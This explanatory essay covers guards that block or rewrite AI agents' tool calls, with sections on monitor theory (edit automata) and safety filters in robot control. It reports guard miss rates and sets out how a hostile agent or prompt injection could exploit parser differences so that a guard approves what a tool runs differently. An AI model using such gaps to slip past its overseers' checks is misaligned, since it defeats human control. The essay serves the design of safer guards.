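# When rewriting an untrusted agent's action is safer than blocking it

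## What a guard can do with an unsafe action

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, such as a payment service, a database or a command line. To use a tool, the agent writes a tool call, a message that names the tool and gives the values (the arguments) for it to use. The action takes effect when ordinary software around the model reads the message and runs the tool, for example to transfer money or delete a database table. Many organisations therefore place a guard between the agent and its tools. A guard is a component that inspects an action before it takes effect and can allow, block or change it.

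A guard can block an unsafe action by refusing to let it run, or rewrite it by changing it and letting the changed version through. Rewriting lets the agent's work continue, but it carries a risk that blocking does not, because the changed action still goes to a tool. The rewrite is safe only if the tool interprets the new version the same way the guard did.

Some guards are short lists of rules and others are language models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard for the company's coding agent that combines the two. File reads, searches and edits inside the user's own project pass without a check. Most other actions go to a second model, which is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent's explanations cannot influence the decision. This model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err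 towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions (false positives), and the second look reduced that to 0.4%. But the second look also increased the share of unsafe actions the guard missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

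### From refusing to editing

A refusal can end the agent's work or interrupt it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing changes to agents before they go live, distinguishes a gate that stops the whole run from one that refuses a single call and lets the agent try again. In the second case, the guard's designer also has to choose what to tell the agent. When the guard in *StepGuard* (2026) blocks a call, the agent receives a prompt to reflect in place of the tool's result, but not the guard's reasons.

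When Anthropic's guard blocks an action, it returns the denial and the reason to the agent as if they were the tool's output, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is there. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) has a similar arrangement, in which the guard can pass an action, block it, or give corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the fault, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

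Some guards ask a person much earlier. The one in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts each tool call into execute, ask or refuse, and attaches a question for the user if it chooses ask. Its check took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask a person to approve actions at run time.

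People tire of these questions, however. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one routine prompt was replaced by a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic guard blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files may refuse more often. Low stakes less easily explain why refusals fell within a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

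All of these choices leave the agent's action unchanged. Replacement discards it and runs an action already known to be safe. For instance, a guard might respond to any request to delete files by running a command that only lists them. The guard only needs to know that the proposed action is unsafe, but the agent makes no progress on its task.

Editing keeps the action but changes part of it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls this operation "Modify". The guard applies a rewriting function *r* to a proposed action *a* and substitutes the result, *a′*, before the action commits. The agent gets *a′* back "as if it had been the original" and reasons from it afterwards. In Tallam's example, an agent puts a sensitive identifier into a tool call. The guard replaces the identifier with a token that stands for it, so the tool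 never receives the raw value. The same operation can rewrite a plan, a search query or a tool's response.

Modify is one of six interventions in Tallam's design. The others pause the agent, refer the decision to a higher authority, narrow the agent's permissions, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll the run back to an earlier state. The design treats allowing and blocking as limiting cases, and a refusal as a pause that never ends. Tallam wants the wider range because indiscriminate blocking destroys an agent's usefulness. This is a design argument; Tallam tested the core of the policy engine but not the complete system with a live agent. The definition of Modify also sets no condition on how the tool reads the rewritten action, *a′*.

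Developers can already build guards that edit an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains how to run a function before each tool call that can change the call's arguments. One example adds a sandbox directory, a walled-off place for files, to the start of every path the agent wants to write to. The developer can let the changed call run at once or show it to the user first. In LangChain, a software framework for building agents, a person can make the edit. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how a reviewer can approve a call, edit its arguments or reject it with feedback. By default, the agent receives a note that a reviewer replaced its call, with the arguments that actually ran and an instruction not to send the original again. The documentation still advises reviewers to keep edits small, since a large one may lead the model to rethink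 its approach and run the tool several times.

AI control research studies how to use models that may be working against their users. It includes a related technique called trusted editing, in which a weaker but trusted model edits a suspicious output instead of discarding it.

### One text, two readers

A guard and a tool usually share only a piece of text. Each has its own parser, which turns the text into a structure the program can act on. To edit a tool call, a guard often parses the text, changes the resulting structure, and then serializes it, which means turning it back into text. The tool then parses the edited text.

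*LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) distinguishes blocking from rewriting in programs that pass input on to other systems. It separates filtering, which rejects bad input, from sanitisation, which alters it. Sanitisation is harder to get right because the same string might end up in a file path, a web address or a database query, and each needs different changes. Even if the receiving system has no bugs, things can go wrong when it parses the string differently from how the sender intended.

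A parser differential occurs when two programs parse the same text into different structures. Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* points out that the fault arises from the interaction of components that may each look free of bugs, and that even two parsers that follow the same standard can disagree where it is ambiguous. The consequences can be serious. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) describes a login check that could be bypassed because two parsers built different structures from one document.

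Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, and a guard caps each payment at 500. The agent submits a payment with the amount written as "1.250". In most English-speaking countries the dot is a decimal point, so this means one and a quarter. In many European countries the dot separates thousands, so it means one thousand two hundred and fifty. The guard follows the English convention and the payment tool follows the European one, so the guard allows a payment that exceeds the cap.

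Suppose the guard can only allow or block. It parses the text as 1.25, which is below the cap, and allows the payment. The tool then parses the same text as 1,250 and pays that amount. Removing the option to rewrite doesn't prevent this error, because the tool parses an allowed action again just as it does a rewritten one.

Suppose instead that the guard edits the text in place, say by deleting only the currency sign in front of the number. The tool still receives "1.250" and pays 1,250, because the edit left the number ambiguous.

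A better edit discards the agent's text and replaces it with the number the guard parsed, written in a canonical form, the single agreed way of writing a value, so that every reader interprets it the same way. If the guard and the tool have agreed on whole cents, the guard sends 125, the tool pays 1.25, and the cap holds. Agreeing on the form matters as much as having a tidy one. Ali and Smith list differing canonical forms among the causes of parser differentials, and the payment guard could easily produce one. If it wrote amounts with a decimal point for a tool that ignores dots, a permitted payment of "6.00" would go out as 600.

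Let G(x) be the amount the guard reads in a text x, and T(x) the amount the tool reads. A guard that passes texts on unchanged enforces the cap only if T(x) is at most 500 for every text x that it allows, including texts its designer never thought of. A guard that serializes with a function S sends S(G(x)) instead, so it needs T(S(v)) = v only for the amounts v that it sends. The agent can still write anything, but the tool receives only texts that the guard wrote, and a developer can test whether the guard and the tool agree on those.

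None of this recovers what the agent meant. If the supplier's invoice was for 1,250, the company has underpaid by 1,248.75, and its books may show the invoice as settled. A guard that refused every amount not already in whole cents would also have enforced the cap without sending a wrong sum, and the agent would have had to write the amount again.

### What "safer" means

For a single action, rewriting is never safer than blocking, because a blocked action does no harm of its own and a rewritten one might. Rewriting can be safer only when judged over the agent's whole run.

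Rewriting an unsafe action is safer than refusing it when, on average, h + R < B, where h is the harm done by the rewritten action, R is the harm in the rest of the run after a rewrite, and B is the harm in the rest of the run after a refusal, including any damage from leaving the work undone. Since h cannot be negative, rewriting can be safer only if a refusal leads to more later harm, on average, than a rewrite does. Finishing more tasks makes rewriting more useful, but does not by itself make it safer.

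A refusal can do harm if it comes partway through a task. If a guard lets an agent debit one account but stops it from crediting the other, the result is worse than if the agent had never started. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which an action had only partly taken effect, and found that about one in four continuations left a violation of the task. The finding concerns partial execution in general, not refusals by a guard, but a guard that blocks an action midway through a task can leave an agent in the same position. A refusal may also provoke further attempts, or leak information to someone who can observe what the guard blocks.

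Blocking legitimate actions may also lead people to switch the guard off, which would extend the harm to later runs. Wang and colleagues argue that a system which blocks such actions without explanation erodes its users' trust. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. These figures are about requests for approval, so they don't measure how many people would abandon a guard because it refused too much. But the temptation is similar, which is why a low false positive rate matters for safety as well as convenience.

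B is also hard to measure. If an agent was never refused, its logs don't show what it does after a refusal, so a company can't use them to predict the effect of a stricter guard. Zhao and colleagues had this problem in a test environment for shell commands, where they couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two refuse-and-retry guards was acceptable. They had to restore the saved state at each point where a guard would have stepped in and let the agent continue from there.

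The answer also depends on why the agent proposed something unsafe. Anthropic lists four reasons. The agent may be overeager, taking more initiative than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as its own. It may have fallen for a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads, meant to make it follow someone else's instructions. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The first two are errors, but in the third an attacker steers the agent, and in the fourth the agent itself may be hostile. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases.

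Whether an agent is mistaken or hostile matters a great deal when a guard rewrites its actions. A mistaken agent triggers a disagreement between parsers only by accident, as when it copies "1.250" from an invoice. A hostile agent, or an attacker steering one, can search for spellings that the guard and the tool read differently, and reuse any it finds every time. The rate of such disagreements in ordinary traffic is therefore a fair guide to the danger from mistakes, but it is almost useless for judging the danger from attack.

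## What a monitor that edits can enforce and one that only stops cannot

Computer scientists studied what a monitor gains from editing actions long before there were AI agents. A monitor watches an ordinary program as it runs and steps in just before the program breaks a rule. The researchers proved which rules each kind of monitor can enforce. In this theory, a run is a sequence of actions, and a policy defines which runs are acceptable.

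### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) deals with monitors that check each step of a program and terminate the program if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating system access checks work this way. In one example, a program may not send messages once it has read a file, because a message could leak the file's contents. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. After that, it terminates the program at any attempt to send a message.

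Schneider proved that monitors that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A policy P is a safety property if, whenever a run s violates P, every run that begins with s also violates it. Halting monitors have this limit because they cannot predict what the program will do next. Suppose a run is unacceptable so far but would become acceptable after one more step. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor has to terminate it now, which also prevents the acceptable run.

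Access control is a safety property, since nothing can undo a forbidden access. A rule that everyone who requests a resource must eventually get it is not a safety property, because anyone still waiting could get it later. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one. Policies on information flow, which limit what an observer can infer from a program's behaviour, fall outside the theory. Whether a run leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have done in other runs, and a monitor observes only the current run.

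In a footnote, Schneider writes that a monitor that replaces an unacceptable step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from one that terminates the program.

### Monitors that edit

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated the monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions. The program submits its actions one at a time, and only what the monitor outputs takes effect. They modelled monitors as automata, abstract machines that move from state to state as they read actions, and defined four kinds:

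- A truncation automaton passes actions on until one would break the policy, and then halts the program. Schneider's monitors are of this kind.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own, but it cannot drop an action and continue.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things, so it can replace an action by dropping it and inserting another.

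A good monitor has to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the monitor's output M(s) obeys the policy P for every run s. Transparency means that M(s) is equivalent in meaning to s whenever s already obeys P. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A monitor that never outputs anything is sound for every policy, because the theory counts a program that has done nothing as acceptable.

The value of editing depends on what counts as keeping a run's meaning. Under the strictest definition, precise enforcement, the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run unchanged before it considers the next one. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, if the program might do anything, all four automata then enforce exactly the safety properties, so a monitor that edits can enforce no more than one that only stops the program. If a policy is not a safety property, some unacceptable run could still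 grow into an acceptable one. The program might stop at the unacceptable point, so the monitor must already have changed something by then. If the program instead goes on to complete the acceptable run, the monitor has altered a run that it should have left alone.

Knowing in advance which runs are possible can help the designer. In one example, a program always acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and then releases it, and the designer wants to allow only one use. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the release through. A truncation automaton has to halt the program at the second use, so the program never releases the resource. Similarly, a guard that refuses an agent's action midway through a bank transfer can leave the transfer half finished.

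Effective enforcement is a looser definition that only requires the output to be equivalent to the original run. Suppose users must authenticate when they log in, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton can drop every unauthenticated login. This doesn't change the outcome for users who then authenticate, and it keeps the forbidden login from taking effect for those who don't. A truncation automaton would have to halt at the unauthenticated login, turning away users who were about to authenticate.

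Insertion works when repeating an action does no harm. Passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after they board, and may show it twice. When someone boards without showing a ticket, an insertion automaton inserts the action of showing it to the driver. If the passenger shows it again later, the run is equivalent to the one the passenger intended.

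### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues' longest example is a market that sells apples. A customer can take n apples, written take(n), pay for n apples, written pay(n), or do other things such as browse. Customers must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. This requirement is not a safety property, because a customer who has taken two apples without paying can still pay for them later. The edit automaton handles an acceptable run as follows.

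| Customer's action | Monitor's output | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| take(2) | nothing | take(2) |
| pay(2) | take(2), pay(2) | nothing |
| pay(1) | nothing | pay(1) |
| browse | browse | pay(1) |
| take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | nothing |

The automaton releases no apples without payment, and an honest customer gets everything they asked for. It only has to remember how many apples the customer has taken or prepaid. If the customer takes apples and then does anything except pay for them, the automaton issues a warning and abandons the transaction.

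None of the weaker automata can do this. At take(2), a truncation automaton must either risk a theft or turn away an honest customer. A suppression automaton can drop take(2), but it cannot restore it when the payment arrives. If the customer pays first, an insertion automaton cannot let the payment through, because the customer may never take the apples, and it cannot insert take(2), because the customer may be about to take them.

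The same method works for any policy that a computer can check on finite runs. The monitor holds back every action until the run so far is acceptable, then releases them all and starts holding again. It leaves an acceptable run unaltered and cuts an unacceptable one to its longest acceptable beginning. Edit automata can therefore effectively enforce every such policy, including the rule that a program must release every resource it acquires, which no halting monitor can enforce.

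However, the proof depends on the strong assumption that the monitor can delay any action without changing what the program does next. To enforce the rule about resources, the monitor would have to hold back the request for a resource until the program had released it, so a program that needed the resource in between would be stuck. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledged the problem in later work, which Khoury and Hallé (2018) quote in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*. For example, a monitor cannot report to the program that an email was sent, hold the email back until the program receives a reply, and then discard it.

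AI agents usually need the result of one action before they can choose the next. If a guard holds back an agent's database query, for example, the agent has nothing to work from. Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement for programs that need an action to return a value before they can continue, but this limits the guard to enforcing safety properties.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reaches the same limit for guards on tool-using agents. Ray's guard must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect, and cannot undo it afterwards. Such a guard can enforce only safety properties, so it enforces strictly fewer policies than edit automata can. Suppose a policy requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's guard has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation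 may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have come next.

Ray also proved that letting a guard replace actions does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce, which fits Schneider's footnote. Replacement can still make the guard more useful, provided that the new action keeps an acceptable run acceptable. The case for rewriting an agent's actions must therefore rest on what happens after a refusal. Ray's theorem leaves out how a block affects the agent's memory and later attempts, which Ray analyses with a separate model. The theorem also assumes that the guard judges every action correctly. This is realistic for a cap on payments, but less so for a rule against emailing personal information, where a fallible model may have to decide what counts as personal.

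Delay is more practical when the action is to show text to a reader. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies the idea to language models that send their answers in chunks. The guard checks each chunk before release and can withhold it, so the forbidden text never reaches the reader.

### Two correct monitors, two different repairs

Transparency protects acceptable runs. For unacceptable runs, the theory requires only that the output obey the policy, leaving open how the monitor should repair them. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried, as an exercise, to derive the market automaton from the general theorem. They failed because the proof constructs a different automaton. The two give equivalent output on acceptable runs but can differ widely on unacceptable ones.

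Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses without paying for it, and then pays for two apples and takes them. Bielova and Massacci expected, from the English description of the policy, that the monitor would replace the theft with a warning and let the rest through, giving warn, browse, pay(2), take(2). The automaton in the example outputs warn, take(2), pay(2), which omits the browsing. The automaton from the proof outputs nothing. After the first unpaid apple, no continuation makes the whole run acceptable, so the monitor never releases the later purchase, even though the customer paid for it. It also cannot issue a warning, because it only releases actions that the customer submitted.

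Both automata are sound and transparent. Bielova and Massacci conclude that, for a bad run, "the only available theoretical fix is amputation". The policy classifies only whole runs, so it doesn't specify which part to fix or how. Even the simplest guard on an AI agent has this problem. If payments are capped at 500 and the agent tries to pay 600, the guard can satisfy the cap by changing the amount to 500, 5 or 0, and a proof of soundness doesn't show which the company wanted.

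One response is to prefer the monitor that changes least. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), had already suggested that, of two monitors that accept the same runs, the better one has the smaller average edit distance. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the program's run into the monitor's output. For the dishonest customer, the repair that Bielova and Massacci expected changes one action out of four, while the automaton from the proof deletes all four. But edit distance ignores the consequences of each change, so sending a payment to the wrong person also counts as only one edit.

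Khoury and Hallé want a stricter requirement for the same reason. They show that if a monitor may drop actions freely and still count as transparent, it can enforce every policy by outputting nothing. In their view, a practical suppression monitor should remove only the actions that violate the policy and keep the rest of the run. This would rule out the automaton from the proof, which discards a legitimate purchase along with the theft. It would not settle how to handle the payment of 600, where only one argument of the action is wrong.

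### Actions that a monitor cannot control

Real monitors also cannot stop or add every action. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. It compares two policies. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by counting ticks after each failure and preventing logins in the meantime. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three ticks have passed without a delivery, the monitor cannot prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the policy. Both policies are safety properties, so a monitor cannot enforce every safety property.

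Khoury and Hallé extended this distinction to four kinds of action. A monitor can insert or suppress a controllable action, such as opening a file. It can suppress an email but may be unable to send one on the program's behalf. It can insert a delay before a request but cannot remove a delay the program has caused. It can only observe other actions. In these terms, Schneider assumed that a monitor can suppress any action, and Ligatti and colleagues assumed that it can also insert any action.

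The more actions a monitor controls, the more policies it can enforce. A monitor that can insert actions can sometimes repair a fault by supplying a missing step. For instance, if a program tries to write to a file it has not opened, the monitor can open the file first. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the policy that every run already satisfies.

A monitor often cannot insert an action because it lacks a secret or a permission. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two parties who must exchange signed documents. If only one party signs, the monitor cannot complete the exchange, because it doesn't have the other party's private key. Similarly, the cable car monitor can only show the driver a ticket if the passenger has one. A guard on an AI agent may be able to stop a payment but lack the authority to correct an earlier one with a refund.

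### One alphabet for monitor and program

The most important assumption for guards on AI agents, which these models make in their first definitions, is that the monitor and the program share an alphabet, a single set of symbols that stand for actions. If the program submits take(2) and the monitor passes it on, take(2) happens. Ligatti and colleagues define the monitor and the program over the same set of actions. Basin and colleagues require policies to refer to the same elements that an observer of the system sees, and add that "their actual meaning is irrelevant for us".

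Some models relax part of this. Khoury and Hallé mention Ligatti and Reddy's mandatory-result automaton, which has separate alphabets for the program and the system that carries out its actions. Ray considers attackers who change how an action appears to the guard's judge, but in Ray's model, when a guard replaces an action with a′, a′ itself takes effect.

A real guard sends text that the tool has to parse. In the earlier example of the payment written as "1.250", the guard is sound under the theory because the amount it parses is below the cap, but the tool pays more than the cap allows.

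A soundness proof covers actions as the guard parses them, so it applies to the real tool only under the conditions already given for the payment guard. The theory of monitors assumes those conditions hold, whether a monitor halts or edits.

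## Replacing or adjusting unsafe actions in machine control

In the theory of monitors, a program that has done nothing is acceptable, so a monitor can always resort to halting the program. A moving machine often lacks this option because it keeps moving when its commands stop. Control engineers have therefore built guards that change unsafe commands and let the machine keep operating, and they have compared several ways of doing so.

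### When doing nothing is unsafe

A quadrotor is a small aircraft held up by four rotors. If a guard blocks a command to a hovering quadrotor and sends nothing in its place, the thrust drops to zero and the aircraft falls almost five metres in the first second. Similarly, a pendulum balanced upright topples without a correcting push, because even the slightest tilt grows.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that "taking no action" is usually one of the actions a controller can choose, most often a command in which every value is zero. A guard has to check this action like any other before relying on it. In the earlier comparison of h + R with B, B (the harm that follows a refusal) now includes the crash, so even a clumsy substitute can be safer than refusing.

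Some machines can stop safely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests guards on a simulated car, for which standing still is a known safe state. One guard simulates the proposed action followed by the actions of a fallback controller. It allows the proposed action only if the car comes to a safe stop within a fixed time in this simulation. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. Even though the car can stop safely, the guard has to do more than block the action, because it must act while the car still has room to stop.

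### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues studied controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more reward. Trial and error is dangerous on a real machine, so the guard works both during and after training. It uses a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the guard has verified that action a is safe when the machine is in state s, and 0 otherwise.

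To compute φ, the guard works out every state the machine could reach after the action. It checks that each of these states is safe and leaves at least one safe action for the next step. The second check is needed because a car that hasn't yet hit a wall may already be too close to stop. The function may return 0 for a safe action, but must never return 1 for an unsafe one. If the machine starts in a state that has a verified action, it can stay safe for the whole run, because every verified action leads only to states that have another.

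Replacement uses φ to decide whether to discard the proposed action a. The action that runs, a′, is given by

a′ = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and a′ = ψ(s) otherwise.

The replacement function ψ takes only the state as input, so the substitute action does not depend on the action the controller proposed. The substitute can come from a fail-safe controller, which is a separate program whose only purpose is to keep the machine safe, or the guard can pick a verified action at random.

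Projection keeps as much of the proposal as it can. It picks the verified action closest to a:

a′ = the action b that minimises dist(a, b), subject to φ(s, b) = 1.

Here dist is a measure of the distance between actions, such as the ordinary distance between two points. The designer often expresses the safety condition as a control barrier function, a quantity h that must not fall below zero. For two robots, h can be the gap between them minus the smallest gap allowed. The guard then allows h to shrink no faster than αh, where α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, the robots may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second when h is 2 metres, but at only half a metre per second when h is half a metre.

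Projection requires the guard to solve an optimisation problem at every step. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that this took 16.9 milliseconds for a team of 20 simulated robots, a third of the time between commands. A guard that instead replaces unsafe actions using a fail-safe controller needs only one safe action.

Masking prevents the controller from proposing an unsafe action. If there are only a few possible actions, the guard checks each one, and the controller chooses among those that pass. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scaled the full range down to the safe range. If commands run from −10 to 10 and only −5 to 5 is safe, a 7 becomes 3.5. A 4 becomes 2 even though it was already safe, whereas replacement and projection would leave it unchanged. This version of masking also requires the safe range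 to have the same centre as the full range, which rules out many real machines.

### A comparison on two machines

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on simulations of an upright pendulum and a quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane, where the task was to hold the machine steady. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. Every guard used the same set of safe states.

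Replacement, projection and masking all kept the machines safe throughout. Without a guard, the controllers still broke the safety limits after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward over the five algorithms and intervened on a smaller share of steps than projection. Masking never changes an unsafe proposal, so Krasowski and colleagues instead measured how far the choice of safe actions had narrowed, which makes its intervention rate harder to compare with the others.

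The benchmark didn't include a guard that only blocks, so it ranks ways of rewriting actions but doesn't measure how much any of them improves on blocking. The two tasks may also favour replacement because the target position lies at the centre of the safe region, where a random safe action may set the agent back only a little. In traffic, a random safe action could take a car well off its route. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

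*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), citing the benchmark, describes replacement as often the easiest method to implement and the best performing. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study of drone flight, also replaces actions that fail the check φ. The substitute can be either provably safe or "simply a well behaved one", which comes with no proof of safety.

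*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) argues against switching outright to a safe controller, because that controller ignores the task and sudden switches make the robot jitter. Its guard instead generates 100 or 200 candidate actions, depending on the task, and picks the one closest to the proposed action among those that pass a safety threshold. If none passes, the guard uses the average action of a controller trained for safety, which isn't guaranteed to pass either.

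The choice of substitute need not limit how well a controller eventually performs. Oh and colleagues proved this for a perfect guard, which intervenes only when an action would move the machine outside the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe. The best safe controller never triggers such a guard, so a learner can still find it. No other controller can do better behind the guard, because only safe actions run, whatever the controller proposes. The proof holds for any safe substitute, but it requires the guard to stay in place after training and doesn't cover how fast the controller learns.

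Real guards only approximate a perfect one. In the tests on the simulated car, a guard that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a guard. The guard that simulated a safe stop allowed none.

### The edge of the safe range

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has the safety constraints in a suitable form, partly because of numerical errors. Small errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the guard had to reuse an earlier solution or hand over to a fail-safe controller. An error can also make the projected action unsafe, since projection usually picks an action on the edge of the safe set.

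Suppose a controller proposes running a machine at speed 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. According to the guard's model, speeds from 0 to 5 are safe, so projection gives 5. If the true limit is 4.9, the machine now runs at an unsafe speed. A guard with the same error in its model that instead replaces 7 with a stored speed of 2 keeps the machine safe.

Replacing an action doesn't correct the model. If the controller proposes 4.95, both guards let it through, as would a guard that can only allow or block. But projection turns every proposal above 5 into exactly 5, where a small error does harm. Projecting to 4.5 instead would leave a margin that keeps the speed safe. Krasowski and colleagues suggest a similar margin that the system learns. A stored action also needs checking, because a value of 2 might be a safe speed but too little thrust to keep an aircraft up.

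Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the machine with none.

Sometimes no safe action is left. Gadipudi and colleagues give the example of a robot coasting towards an obstacle too fast for any available acceleration to satisfy the safety constraints. Their guard then allows some violation of the constraints but penalises it in the optimisation, so it still returns an action. *FAITH* (2026), a method for guarding machines with many moving parts, notes more generally that projection doesn't define a least harmful action when every action breaks the constraint. The action closest to the proposal changes the command least, but it may not do the least damage.

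### What the guard's model has to cover

A guard computes φ from a model of the machine, so its guarantee holds for the real machine only if the model covers everything the machine can do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. The model can be much simpler than the machine, but M(s, a), the set of states it predicts after action a, must contain F(s, a), the set of states the real machine could reach.

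In the quadrotor benchmark, the guard allowed for random disturbances that could accelerate the aircraft by up to 0.1 metres per second squared in each direction. The proof would hold even if an opponent chose the worst disturbance within that limit at every step, but it would not cover a real gust that exceeded the limit. The guard also needs to know the machine's state to within a known error, because otherwise its check may not apply to the machine's actual state.

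Engineers can widen the model to cover more possibilities, but the guard then rejects more harmless actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a guard with too cautious a model could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. They also describe work by Fulton and Platzer, who added a monitor that checks the model against the machine's observed behaviour. The monitor can detect a wrong model only after the machine has done something the model ruled out.

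The payment guard similarly depended on the tool reading each amount as the guard did. In both cases, the guard relies on predicting an outcome that something outside it determines.

Small modeling errors are easier to handle in machine control because similar commands usually have similar effects, so a margin can absorb them. By contrast, if one parser reads "1.250" as 1.25 and another reads it as 1,250, the values differ by a factor of a thousand, which no modest margin covers. Projection also depends on a meaningful distance between actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that this distance may not exist when the actions are separate choices rather than points on a scale. An AI agent's tool calls are often separate choices.

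### What the controller learns from corrected actions

A guard that rewrites actions also changes what the controller learns. In the speed limit example, proposals of 6, 7 and 10 all become 5. The machine does the same thing and gets the same reward each time, so the controller can't learn from the reward that 6 was closer to the limit than 10. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

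Many learning algorithms have two parts, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor improves by shifting its proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Under projection, all unsafe actions on a line running straight out from the edge of the safe set are replaced with the same safe action. An accurate critic therefore gives them all the same value, and the actor gets no signal to move back towards safety. When Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified quadrotor, the actor's proposals never reached the safe set, and even after projection they would have missed the best safe action.

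Some designers build the projection into the controller, so the learning algorithm can calculate how changing a proposal changes the action that runs. This makes aliasing worse. The projected speed is 5 for any proposal above 5, so its rate of change there is zero. When the projection is outside the controller, the critic has to learn its effect from experience. The critic is usually a little inaccurate, and its errors can leave the actor some slope to follow. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise shows that projection can remove the learning signal and leave training stuck indefinitely. In Markgraf and colleagues' tests with TD3, whose actor proposes a single definite action, several training runs with built-in projection failed to converge. With A2C, which chooses actions at random from a learned distribution, the two designs learned identically.

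Replacement removes even more information about the unsafe proposal, because the substitute action doesn't depend on it at all. Yet replacement did better than projection in the benchmark, so aliasing alone can't explain projection's weaker results there.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the guard intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues used w‖a − a′‖², the squared distance between the proposed action and the action that ran, multiplied by a weight w. With a weight of 0.1, a proposed speed of 6 gets a penalty of 0.1, a 7 gets 0.4 and a 10 gets 2.5, so the controller receives more reward for proposing speeds closer to the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues had found that even a constant penalty for each intervention helped. On the quadrotor, it gave controllers using replacement or projection higher rewards than the unguarded controllers received on average.

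But the size of the penalty matters, because the controller is no longer rewarded for the task alone. The results below are for TD3 with the guard outside the controller. Returns are total rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Penalty weight | Average interventions | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | none | 194 | −49.4 |
| Quadrotor | 2.0 | 46 | −42.8 |
| Pendulum | none | 0.01 | −11.5 |
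| Pendulum | 2.0 | 0 | −45.5 |
| Navigation | none | 84 | −34.2 |
| Navigation | 2.0 | 97 | −48.1 |

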